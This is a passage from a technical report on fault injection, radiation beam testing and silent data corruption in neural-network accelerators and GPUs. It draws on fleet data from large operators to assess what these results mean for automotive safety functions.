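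The late detections count as failures because the hazard could already have occurred. Sini and colleagues also ignore any detection after the allowed time, but they divide the number of detected faults by all injections, including those with no effect. In this example, their formula would give 660 out of 4,000, or 16.5%. The difference may be small for faults in a program counter, which usually have a visible effect, but it is large for a neural network that masks most faults.

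The margin of error is about three percentage points either way, based on the number of harmful faults (700) rather than the number of injections (4,000). The team must also weight each group of locations by its failure rate before using the result in the ISO metrics described earlier.

### Recovery from transient faults, detection of permanent ones

Transient and permanent faults need different tests, with different pass criteria:

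| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | once, at a random moment | held, or reapplied after every write |
| What the test checks | whether the next inference is correct | whether the system detects the fault in time and reaches the safe state |
| After a restart | the function may resume | the function must stay off, or detect the fault again before use |
| Effect of rerunning the inference | usually corrects the error | can repeat the error |

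The recovery test compares the next inference with the golden run for the same frame. A flipped activation should be gone by then, but a flipped weight may remain in memory. A single correct result is weak evidence of recovery because a wrong weight may affect the output only for certain images, so the team should continue the replay longer and then compare a checksum of the weights in memory with the expected value.

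How hard it is to hold a bit at a fixed value depends on where the bit is. Inference only reads the weights, so the tester can set a weight bit once and set it again after each reload. For a value that changes often, a debugger can use a watchpoint, which stops the processor whenever it writes to a chosen address, so the debugger can set the bit again. If each stop takes a millisecond and the program writes to the address 10,000 times per frame, the stops add 10 seconds to a frame that should take a tenth of a second. The test could still show whether a checksum detects the stuck bit, but it could not measure the detection time. A debugger also cannot hold most signals inside an accelerator, so the tester would need an FPGA version of the chip, a circuit model or one of the instruction-level tools described earlier.

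Rerunning an inference is a common protection that works for transient faults but can miss permanent ones. If a particle strike corrupts an activation during the first run, the second run will almost certainly be correct. The two results then differ, and a third run can show which is right. With a broken multiplier, both runs send the same numbers through the same faulty circuit and produce the same wrong answer, which passes the comparison.

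A rerun is more likely to detect a permanent fault if it uses the hardware differently. In the systolic array described earlier, a stuck bit in one column always corrupted the same four channels. If the software shifts the channels by one column for the second run, the fault affects different channels, and the two results will probably disagree. The software can then run a self-test to confirm that the hardware is faulty. The shift does not help with a fault in a part that handles every channel, such as a shared memory controller.

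A short disturbance can leave part of the system in a wrong state, so some faults do not fit neatly into either group. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) exposed a board to a proton beam while its accelerator repeatedly classified ten small photographs. In one block of 100 inferences, the first 61 answers were right and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although none of the photographs showed one. The images kept changing during those 39 inferences, so rerunning any one of the inferences would very probably have produced "bird" again.

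None of the usual monitors detected the error. The program kept running and produced an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds, its normal rate. The operating system logged no related error, and the power supply readings looked normal. A memory test had passed just before the block started. Memon and colleagues conclude that such systems need checks on the content of the output. One option is to insert a stored test image after every tenth inference, which would have exposed the error within about a quarter of a second. The software would need test images from at least two classes, because an accelerator that always outputs "bird" would pass a test that used only bird images.

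The test must also establish which recovery action works. The 39 wrong answers stopped when the experiment reloaded the accelerator's configuration and the model, as it did after every block. The next block failed to complete, so it is unclear whether the reload had removed the cause. Over the whole experiment, radiation or something that coincided with it interrupted the software seven times. Restarting the program was enough in two cases, four needed a reboot or board reset, and one ended only after the team switched off both the beam and the power. Booting Linux takes about a minute on such a board, far longer than the 0.5 seconds in the example above. A safety case can therefore rely on a reboot to restore the function, but not to prevent the hazard.

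### Ways to reach the inside of the chip

The main methods differ in what they can reach and how precisely they can target it:

| Method | What it reaches | Control over location | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug port | processor registers, memory, some accelerator control registers | a chosen bit | low |
| Built-in test features | protected memories, and flip-flops that the factory test can access | a chosen bit, if the manufacturer documents the feature | low for equipment, but may need the manufacturer's help |
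| FPGA configuration memory | logic and wiring of a circuit on an FPGA | a chosen bit, though its function may be unknown | low |
| Particle beam | everything in the beam | an area of the board | high |

A debug port gives engineers access to a processor while they develop its software. Using it requires no changes to the program under test, so it is well suited to testing the product's own binary. Sini and colleagues controlled their emulator through GDB, an ordinary debugger, partly so that they could later use the same method on real chips. The port mainly reaches what the processor can read or write. It can corrupt a weight in memory or a register that holds the address of the accelerator's input, but usually not a partial sum inside the accelerator. Manufacturers often lock the port on finished products for security, in which case the tester needs an unlocked sample of the same chip.

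Built-in test features vary more between chips. Some memories with error-correcting codes let software store deliberately wrong check bits, so that the next read reports an error. This quickly tests every step from the memory's alarm to the safe state, but it does not show how a wrong number would affect the network, because the hardware corrects or reports the error first. Many chips also have scan chains, which connect flip-flops in a long line so that a factory tester can read and set them. A tester could stop the clock, shift out the chip's state, change one bit and shift the state back in. This reaches flip-flops that no program can access, but it is of little use for measuring reaction times because the chip is not running normally during the process.

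An FPGA's configuration memory determines what each logic block does and how the wires connect the blocks, so a flipped bit there can alter the circuit itself. The change lasts until something rewrites that bit, which on many devices happens only when the system starts. A particle can therefore cause a fault that behaves like a permanent one, persisting when the inference is rerun, but disappears when the device reloads its configuration. Deliberately flipping configuration bits is also a convenient way to imitate permanent defects without damaging a board.

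In their 2021 comparison of methods, Ruospo and colleagues note that results from FPGA configuration memory can vary between devices and with temperature. They warn that running such tests on several devices in parallel may give unrealistic results. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, which used electromagnetic pulses to disturb a finished accelerator chip, adds that fault rates from FPGAs do not translate directly to such chips. Pulses and lasers can be aimed at part of a chip, so they are more precise than a beam but less precise than a debug port.

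Particle beams disturb the processor's silicon itself, including parts that no other method reaches. Beam tests are expensive, which Ruospo and colleagues attribute to facility access, special equipment and how seldom teams can reuse irradiated devices. The experimenter cannot choose which bit to disturb or when, and normally sees only the final output. Beams are poorly suited to studying permanent faults because the experimenter cannot choose where radiation damage occurs, and the damage may ruin the chip.

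### Fourteen networks on an FPGA accelerator

Buccellato and colleagues injected faults into the configuration memory of the Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), an accelerator that AMD supplies for its FPGAs. AMD keeps the design confidential, so they first used a tool named PyXEL to find which configuration bits the accelerator occupies. For each injection, they flipped one of those bits in the configuration file, loaded the file onto the board, and had the network classify 500 images.

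Each injection took about 10.5 seconds, including 9.4 seconds to load the configuration. At that rate, 5,000 injections for each of the 14 networks take about eight and a half days on one board, or almost three days on three boards. The fault was already present when the network started, so the experiment shows how a network performs on a damaged circuit, but not what happens when a bit flips during an inference.

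For comparison, the team injected faults into the same networks in software, by flipping one bit of a weight or fixing one bit of an activation at 1:

| Injected fault | No effect | Only the confidence scores changed | Up to 10% of answers changed | More than 10% of answers changed | Crash or hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration bit on the board | 86.1% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Weight, in software | 0.1% | 50.1% | 24.5% | 25.2% | 0% |
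| Activation, in software | 22.8% | 58.0% | 12.7% | 6.5% | 0% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software injection tends to underestimate the impact of faults, but this is true only for faults that had some effect. Of these, 98% of the hardware faults changed at least one answer or stopped the device, compared with 50% of the weight faults and 25% of the activation faults. Among all injected faults, hardware faults had the lowest rate, at about 14%, compared with 50% for weight faults and 19% for activation faults.

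The comparison also changes the number format as well as the injection method. The board ran the networks with 8-bit integers, while the software tests used 32-bit floating point, whose exponent bits are sensitive to faults. Injecting the software faults into the 8-bit versions would be a fairer test. The team acknowledges that software injection may still be a valid approximation for faults in stored data, and leaves this question to future work.

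The 14 networks reacted similarly to the hardware faults but very differently to the software faults. All the networks received the same set of hardware faults, so differences between fault samples cannot hide a difference between networks. A damaged circuit probably affects so much of the calculation that the details of the network matter less. If so, choosing a network that tolerates flipped weights may do little to protect against faults in the configuration memory.

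### Measuring failure rates in a beam

Unlike the other methods, a beam experiment can measure how often failures occur. The result is a cross-section, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues define as the effective sensitive area within which a particle produces a fault. The experimenter divides the number of events $N$ by the fluence $\Phi$, the number of particles that passed through each square centimetre:

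$$\sigma = \frac{N}{\Phi}$$

Multiplying this by the natural particle flux gives the expected failure rate in normal use. At sea level the flux is about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. Suppose a chip produces 100 wrong outputs in 10 hours at ChipIR, a British facility whose beam delivers about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. The fluence is $1.26 \times 10^{11}$ neutrons per square centimetre, so the cross-section is about $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$ cm². The failure rate is then

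$$7.9 \times 10^{-10} \times 13 \times 10^{9} \approx 10 \text{ FIT}$$

The beam in this example is almost a billion times as intense as natural radiation, so the 10 hours correspond to about a million years of use. This scaling is valid only if two particles rarely cause errors in the same run, because in normal operation they almost never would. The GPU experiments in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* kept the rate below one error per 1,000 runs. A software watchdog restarted programs that stopped responding, and a network-controlled switch cut the power to the host computer if the computer itself stopped responding.

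That team tested four networks on two NVIDIA GPUs, the K40 and the V100, for at least 24 hours each. Crashes and hangs were more common than silent corruptions in every configuration. ResNet and Faster R-CNN, an object detector, had silent corruption rates more than ten times that of YOLO, a simpler detector. The team published only relative rates to protect business-sensitive information, so an engineer cannot compare them with a limit in FIT.

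Error-correcting codes reduced silent corruption on the K40 by only 14% to 22%. They also increased crashes by up to 30%, because the hardware stops the program when it finds an error it cannot correct. In the first version of YOLO, the share of silent corruptions that changed the detected objects rose from 8% without the codes to 61% with them. Since total silent corruption fell by 21%, this would mean that these critical errors became about six times as frequent. Error correction has no obvious way to cause them, so the increase may partly reflect small numbers of events. It is safer to conclude, as the team did, that the codes did not reduce critical errors, probably because many of those errors start in unprotected arithmetic and scheduling circuits.

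More recent experiments cover accelerators built for neural networks. *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) reports 266 hours of neutron-beam tests on Google's small Coral accelerator. A small computer outside the beam, connected to each accelerator by USB, compared every output with the golden one, so it is reasonable to attribute all the observed errors to the accelerator. A large transformer with 16 attention heads, the units that relate parts of an image to each other, failed 5.3 times as often as a smaller one with eight. Most errors changed only the confidence scores. The paper equates the 266 hours with 258 billion years of natural exposure, but its own conversion of 1,844 years per minute gives about 29 million years.

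*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), a study of data centres in orbit, reports proton tests of one of Google's much larger data-centre TPUs. The table puts its results next to those of Memon and colleagues, whose board used an FPGA accelerator:

| Chip | Event | Cross-section |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | silent data corruption | 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² |
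| Google TPU | uncorrectable memory error | about 3 × 10⁻⁹ cm² |
| Google TPU | system crash | about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ cm² |
| FPGA board, wide beam | episode of wrong outputs | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² |
| FPGA board, wide beam | interruption of the software | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² |

The TPU had one silent corruption for every 14 to 20 rad of radiation. If a satellite received 100 rad a year from similar particles, each chip would silently corrupt its results about five to seven times a year. That rate could be acceptable for a chatbot but not for a controller. The TPU is a far larger chip than the FPGA accelerator and does far more work, and the tests used different programs and defined an event differently, so these figures do not show that the TPU is a worse design.

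The balance between crashes and wrong outputs depends largely on which parts of the system are in the beam. Coelho and colleagues saw few crashes because the accelerator's driver ran on the computer outside the beam. On the FPGA board, Linux ran on the same chip as the accelerator, and interruptions outnumbered episodes of wrong outputs by seven to two. An automotive chip that combines a processor and an accelerator would be closer to the FPGA board. A team that irradiates only the accelerator could therefore seriously underestimate how often the function becomes unavailable.

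Beam results are also uncertain. Memon and colleagues observed only two episodes of wrong outputs, so the 95% interval for the cross-section for wrong outputs runs from $2.0 \times 10^{-11}$ to $5.9 \times 10^{-10}$ cm², a thirtyfold range. They count the 39 "bird" answers as one episode because one corrupted state caused them all. All nine of their events began while a wide beam also covered the memory chip, and none occurred under a narrower beam aimed at the processor. Either the exposure of the memory or the radiation the board had already received could explain this difference, because the team used the narrow beam first.

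Collecting more events takes a lot of beam time. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a test of a network on another type of FPGA, needed more than 27 hours of exposure for six passes through 60,000 images. The team could copy out the memory after a run and count the flipped bits in the weights separately from the wrong answers. This count provides some of the information that beam tests normally lack.

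### Whether simulated rates agree with the beam

The GPU study also tested whether instruction-level injection can reproduce the effects of a beam. The team used its extended version of NVBitFI to inject four types of fault into YOLOv3: a single flipped bit, a random value in one thread, random values across a whole warp, and zeros across a whole warp. The whole-warp patterns came from earlier circuit simulations.

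Single bit flips in software produced far fewer critical errors than the beam. The mix of all four types produced 3.5 times as many as single flips in 16-bit arithmetic and 8.7 times as many in 32-bit arithmetic, which came close to the beam results, where 21% and 27% of silent corruptions were critical. Much of the gap between single flips and the beam comes from how errors spread. A particle in the beam often corrupted a whole line or rectangle of a matrix, whereas a bit flipped in software always corrupted a single element.

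The simulation was not fully independent of the beam test it agrees with. To save time, the team injected faults only while the network processed frames that had already led to critical errors in the beam. Those frames may be unusually sensitive, which would raise the simulated share of critical errors. The comparison also covers only the severity of errors, not their hourly rate. An engineer can conclude that single-bit flips are too mild a test for a GPU, but not that the mix of four faults would predict another network's failure rate.

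Predicting the rate itself requires both methods. Experimenters first use a beam to measure how often each type of instruction or memory produces a wrong value, then use injection to estimate how often a wrong value corrupts the program's output. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) took this approach with small test programs, each exercising one type of instruction on a K40. The error bars were still wide after more than 15 hours of beam time on a single GPU.

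*Demystifying GPU Reliability* compared such predictions with beam tests equivalent to more than 13 million years of natural exposure. For most programs, the predicted rate of silent corruption was within a factor of five of the measured rate. This is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is likely to fail once in ten years or once in ten thousand, but a prediction of 5 FIT can't show that a chip meets a 10 FIT limit, because the true rate could be 25 FIT.

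Combining the methods also shows where the dangerous errors start. Coelho and colleagues ran separate parts of a vision transformer in the beam, saved the corrupted outputs, and later inserted them into the complete model on a computer. Errors in the transformer layers were the most frequent but seldom changed the classification. Errors in the first step, which turns the image into patches, changed it in about 15% of cases in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. This step is a tiny part of the calculation, so running it twice would protect against transient faults and add little computation.

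## Hardware faults observed in deployed processors

In injection and beam tests, the experimenter chooses what disturbs the chip, but chips also develop faults in normal service. The best public evidence on these faults comes from companies with large data centres, which run so many processors that even rare defects turn up regularly. Many of these defects make a chip occasionally miscalculate on certain data without reporting an error.

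### The first reports from large fleets

Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, 2021) tested hundreds of thousands of servers at Facebook, now Meta, by running calculations with known answers. They found hundreds of faulty processors, or very roughly one per thousand servers, which was orders of magnitude more than simulations of radiation-induced errors had predicted.

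One case began with missing files. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size, and on one server the result was sometimes zero, so the software skipped the file. The server's logs showed nothing wrong. The engineers eventually traced the error to core 59 of the processor, which miscalculated certain powers of 1.1:

| Calculation, ignoring decimals | Correct result | Result on the faulty processor |
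|---|---|---|
| 1.1³ | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1⁷⁸ | 1,692 | 1,692 |
| 1.1¹⁰⁷ | 26,854 | 32,809 |

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem at Google and calls such cores "mercurial". According to passages quoted in the blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), Google discovered them after a harmless change to a software library made servers use some rare instructions more often and a few machines kept producing wrong results. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines and withheld the exact rate for business reasons.

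One of Google's faulty cores encrypted data incorrectly, but its decryption error cancelled the encryption error. The data was therefore intact when decrypted on that core but gibberish when decrypted on any other. Checking a result on the hardware that produced it can thus miss a fault completely, for example when an inference is rerun on a processor with a broken multiplier.

The type of test also affects how many defects operators find and how quickly. Meta (2022) reported that short tests running alongside normal work found 70% of the fleet's corruptions within 15 days, while tests on machines temporarily out of service could take six months to find the same ones. Only the out-of-service tests could find the other 30%.

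### Reports on AI accelerators

Later reports cover the chips that run neural networks. Meta (2025) reported about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from radiation. It attributed the increase to denser accelerator chips, although its 2021 tests had already found a similar share of faulty CPUs. Neither figure has a time period, so an engineer cannot convert it to failures per billion device-hours (FIT).

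Two 2026 papers describe GPUs used to train language models at ByteDance. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for defects by replaying suspicious training steps on two groups of GPUs. They kept the random choices and the order of every addition the same, so healthy GPUs had to produce bit-identical results.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, checked calculations during training. Some calculations happen twice anyway, because recomputing a result can save memory, and the tool compares the two results. For a matrix multiplication $C = AB$, it uses the identity

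$$C\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The left side adds up each row of the result, and the right side obtains the same sums without calculating $AB$. If they differ by more than rounding can explain, the tool repeats the multiplication and compares the bits. It checks only a sample of multiplications, and the whole system slowed training by 0.86%.

For comparison, the table includes Meta's Llama 3 training run, with figures from the engineering commentary *Silent Data Corruption Meets Stochastic Software* (2026).

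| Source | Population | Detection | Found | Kind of defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (2025) | AI and other hardware, number not given | periodic tests, short tests during normal work, analysis of program exceptions | about 1 fault per 1,000 devices | mostly flaws in the silicon, some appearing after months of use |
| Llama 3 run | 16,384 GPUs for 54 days | not described | 6 incidents | not described |
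| Zheng and colleagues | large GPU cluster, number not given | replay of real training steps | 40 faulty GPUs, 23 of them studied in detail | ageing arithmetic circuits |
| Lei and colleagues | 35 million GPU-hours | checksums and repeated calculations | 18 incidents on 13 GPUs | mainly arithmetic, at least one memory fault |

The Llama 3 run used about 21 million GPU-hours, so its six incidents correspond to roughly 280 FIT. The 18 incidents at ByteDance correspond to about 510 FIT, or 370 FIT if each faulty GPU counts once. These rates are far above the 10 FIT limit mentioned earlier for safety-critical car functions, but a training GPU is much larger than most car processors and runs under much heavier load.

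The rates depend heavily on detection. Only three of the 18 ByteDance incidents caused a visible failure, so without the new checks the team might have counted only those three. The rate also fell as the team removed faulty GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to five in the second. The two ByteDance studies may cover some of the same machines, so they may not be fully independent.

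Other reports give less detail. Google has seen silent corruption every one to two weeks in its TPU clusters, according to Zheng and colleagues. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the new problems Meta had to solve when it began training on AMD GPUs, but gives no count.

### Why many defects fit neither standard model

Most faults in deployed processors recurred, unlike a single random bit flip. Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected happened again on the same GPU, seconds to days later.

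A stuck bit is harder to rule out, because one deep inside a circuit affects only the calculations that use it and so can also produce errors that depend on the data. Core 59 gave the same wrong answers every time the engineers repeated their test, which is compatible with a stuck bit. Unlike Core 59, the ByteDance GPUs sometimes gave right answers and sometimes wrong ones for the same calculation on the same data. On one of these GPUs, Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication, which they repeated about 920,000 times. The correct value was $-8.58 \times 10^{20}$, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

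A slow circuit can give wrong results for some inputs and correct results for others. When a chip adds 127 and 1 in binary, a carry has to pass through seven positions before the top bit is right. Adding 64 and 1 needs no carry. If a worn transistor delays the carry slightly, the chip may read the first sum too early and still get the second one right. Whether the delay causes an error can also depend on temperature and supply voltage. Meta lists voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age among the conditions that affect silent errors, and Dixit and colleagues name late signals as one possible cause.

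Zheng and colleagues found that the share of replays with an error ranged from 100% on some GPUs to one in a hundred million on others. The number format also mattered. They examined four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication:

| Number format | GPUs with wrong results |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, ordinary cores | 3 of 4 |
| 64-bit floating point, ordinary cores | 3 of 4 |
| 8-bit integer, tensor cores | 2 of 4 |
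| 16-bit floating point, tensor cores | 0 of 4 |

A test in one number format can miss a defect that affects another. Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for high-precision numbers fail more often because they are larger, but four GPUs are too few to establish this, and Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose matrix unit failed on 16-bit numbers.

Many defects also appeared late. Only a quarter of the cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked were found before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after it. Once errors began, they usually became more frequent. The probable cause, according to the GPU vendor's analysis, is that heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

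A restart can hide a hardware fault. One of Lei and colleagues' GPUs had a known memory fault but passed every offline test after a reboot, and the fault returned a month later. A car that re-enables pedestrian detection after one clean self-test could therefore be running it on a faulty processor. Measuring a fault can also hide it. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results, two faulty GPUs produced fewer errors, probably because the extra code changed the timing.

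### How closely injected faults match

Some injected faults closely resemble faults seen in deployed processors. Lei and colleagues traced the errors in one GPU to a single execution unit, number 94, which failed only on matrix instructions. The wrong values appeared at regular intervals in the output, mostly in groups of four. An instruction-level injection tool can imitate this fault fairly well if it corrupts one type of instruction on one unit, and only some of the time.

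Another GPU changed one bit of a stored 32-bit number between writing and reading it, the same change that a software injection tool makes. The memory had error correction, but it reported no error. Error correction is therefore not enough reason to leave stored bits out of a test, although one case is too few to estimate how often it fails.

For faults in the GPU's logic, a single flipped bit is often a poor imitation. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, injected stuck bits into a gate-level model of a data-centre GPU and examined 600 million wrong output values:

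| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.7% |
| Ordinary number with one or more flipped bits | 48.3% |
| Infinity or not-a-number | 1.0% |

Fewer than 40% of the values with flipped bits had only one wrong bit, and exponent bits were the least likely to flip. By contrast, Tung and colleagues cite a study of Alibaba's CPUs in which single-bit flips made up 72% to 98% of cases. The best fault model therefore depends on the type of processor.

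The high share of zeros may be partly due to the experimental setup. The output memory contained zeros at the start, so a calculation that the GPU skipped left a zero behind. A product that reuses its memory would instead keep a normal-looking value from an earlier calculation, perhaps from the previous camera frame.

Range checks on activations will probably do worse against these hardware defects than against random bit flips. They worked well in the earlier software experiments because most of the harmful weight faults produced enormous numbers. The zeros, leftover values and small errors that these defects produce usually stay within the permitted range. One of the faulty GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied was typically wrong by less than 0.001. However, a small error is less likely to change the network's answer.

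Tung and colleagues propose that software tools draw injected errors from the measured distribution and repeat them at the regular intervals seen in the GPU's memory. That would be an improvement, but the distribution comes from constant stuck bits in a simulation. To imitate the ByteDance defects, a tester would also have to make the fault depend on the data and vary how often it appears.

A self-test's high detection rate for stuck bits does not guarantee a similar rate for intermittent faults. The self-test on Samsung's neural processor detected about 90% of injected stuck bits in one block. In service, standard offline tools found only 20% to 37.5% of the faulty GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' study, and the vendor's diagnostics found two of the eight faulty GPUs that Lei and colleagues tested. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because all eight had already passed strict screening, which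 removes GPUs whose faults are easy to detect.

Transient faults remain a concern, even though Lei and colleagues confirmed none in 35 million hours. If their checks had covered every calculation, that result would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 86 FIT by the $3/n$ rule. The checks covered only some calculations, so the rate could be higher.

### Wrong answers during inference

There appears to be no public case in which investigators traced a deployed neural network's wrong answer to a defective chip. Meta warns that silent errors can affect recommendations and language model output, but names no incident. NVIDIA engineers call the effect on training and inference "poorly understood" in the abstract of their @Scale conference talk, *Silent Errors in Large-Scale LLM Training*.

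*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence from training, as ByteDance does. Ma's team trained models on healthy machines and on defective ones that a cloud provider had taken out of production. According to Zheng and colleagues, the experiments showed that a defect can move a model's weights far from the values they would otherwise have reached while the training loss looks normal. Inference uses many of the same matrix multiplications, so a chip that gets them wrong during training could also get them wrong during inference.

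The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because they are very hard to trace to a defective chip. Suppose one chip in a thousand is defective and corrupts 1% of its answers. Across the fleet, that adds one wrong answer in 100,000. A network that is wrong 5% of the time already makes 5,000 mistakes in the same number of answers. The operator could look for chips with unusually high error rates, but measuring those rates requires the right answers, which are usually unknown in service.

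Repeating a request rarely exposes a defective GPU. *Silent Data Corruption Meets Stochastic Software* describes an engineer who reruns a suspicious prompt, gets a good answer from a different GPU and stops investigating. Hardware monitoring may also miss the defect. Zheng and colleagues found that error logs, performance counters, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same on defective GPUs as on healthy ones.

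A car maker could investigate a suspected hardware fault more easily if the car recorded its camera frames and the network's raw outputs. Engineers could replay the frames on a fault-free chip with the same software and compare the outputs bit for bit. A difference would suggest a hardware fault, as long as the software always performs the calculation in the same order.

### Limits of the fleet data

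All these counts leave out undetected errors. Zheng and colleagues report that their tool covers 100% of faulty GPUs, counting only confirmed ones. Lei and colleagues searched for missed defects with other methods and found only one more faulty GPU, with the fault in a part of the calculation that their tool did not check. They acknowledge that others may remain.

Fault rates from data centres also don't transfer directly to cars. Chip makers aim for about 100 defective parts per million in commercial products and close to zero in automotive ones, according to the research blog Computer Architecture Today. Automotive chips often have extra protection, such as paired cores that check each other. But they are also exposed to vibration, cold starts and hot summers, while data-centre operators control the temperature and can replace a suspect chip within hours.

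Wear also depends on use. A GPU that runs continuously for a year accumulates 8,760 operating hours, which would take 24 years in a car driven for an hour a day. If only operating hours mattered, most private cars would never reach the number at which many of the ByteDance defects appeared, while a robotaxi driven 16 hours a day would reach it in 18 months.
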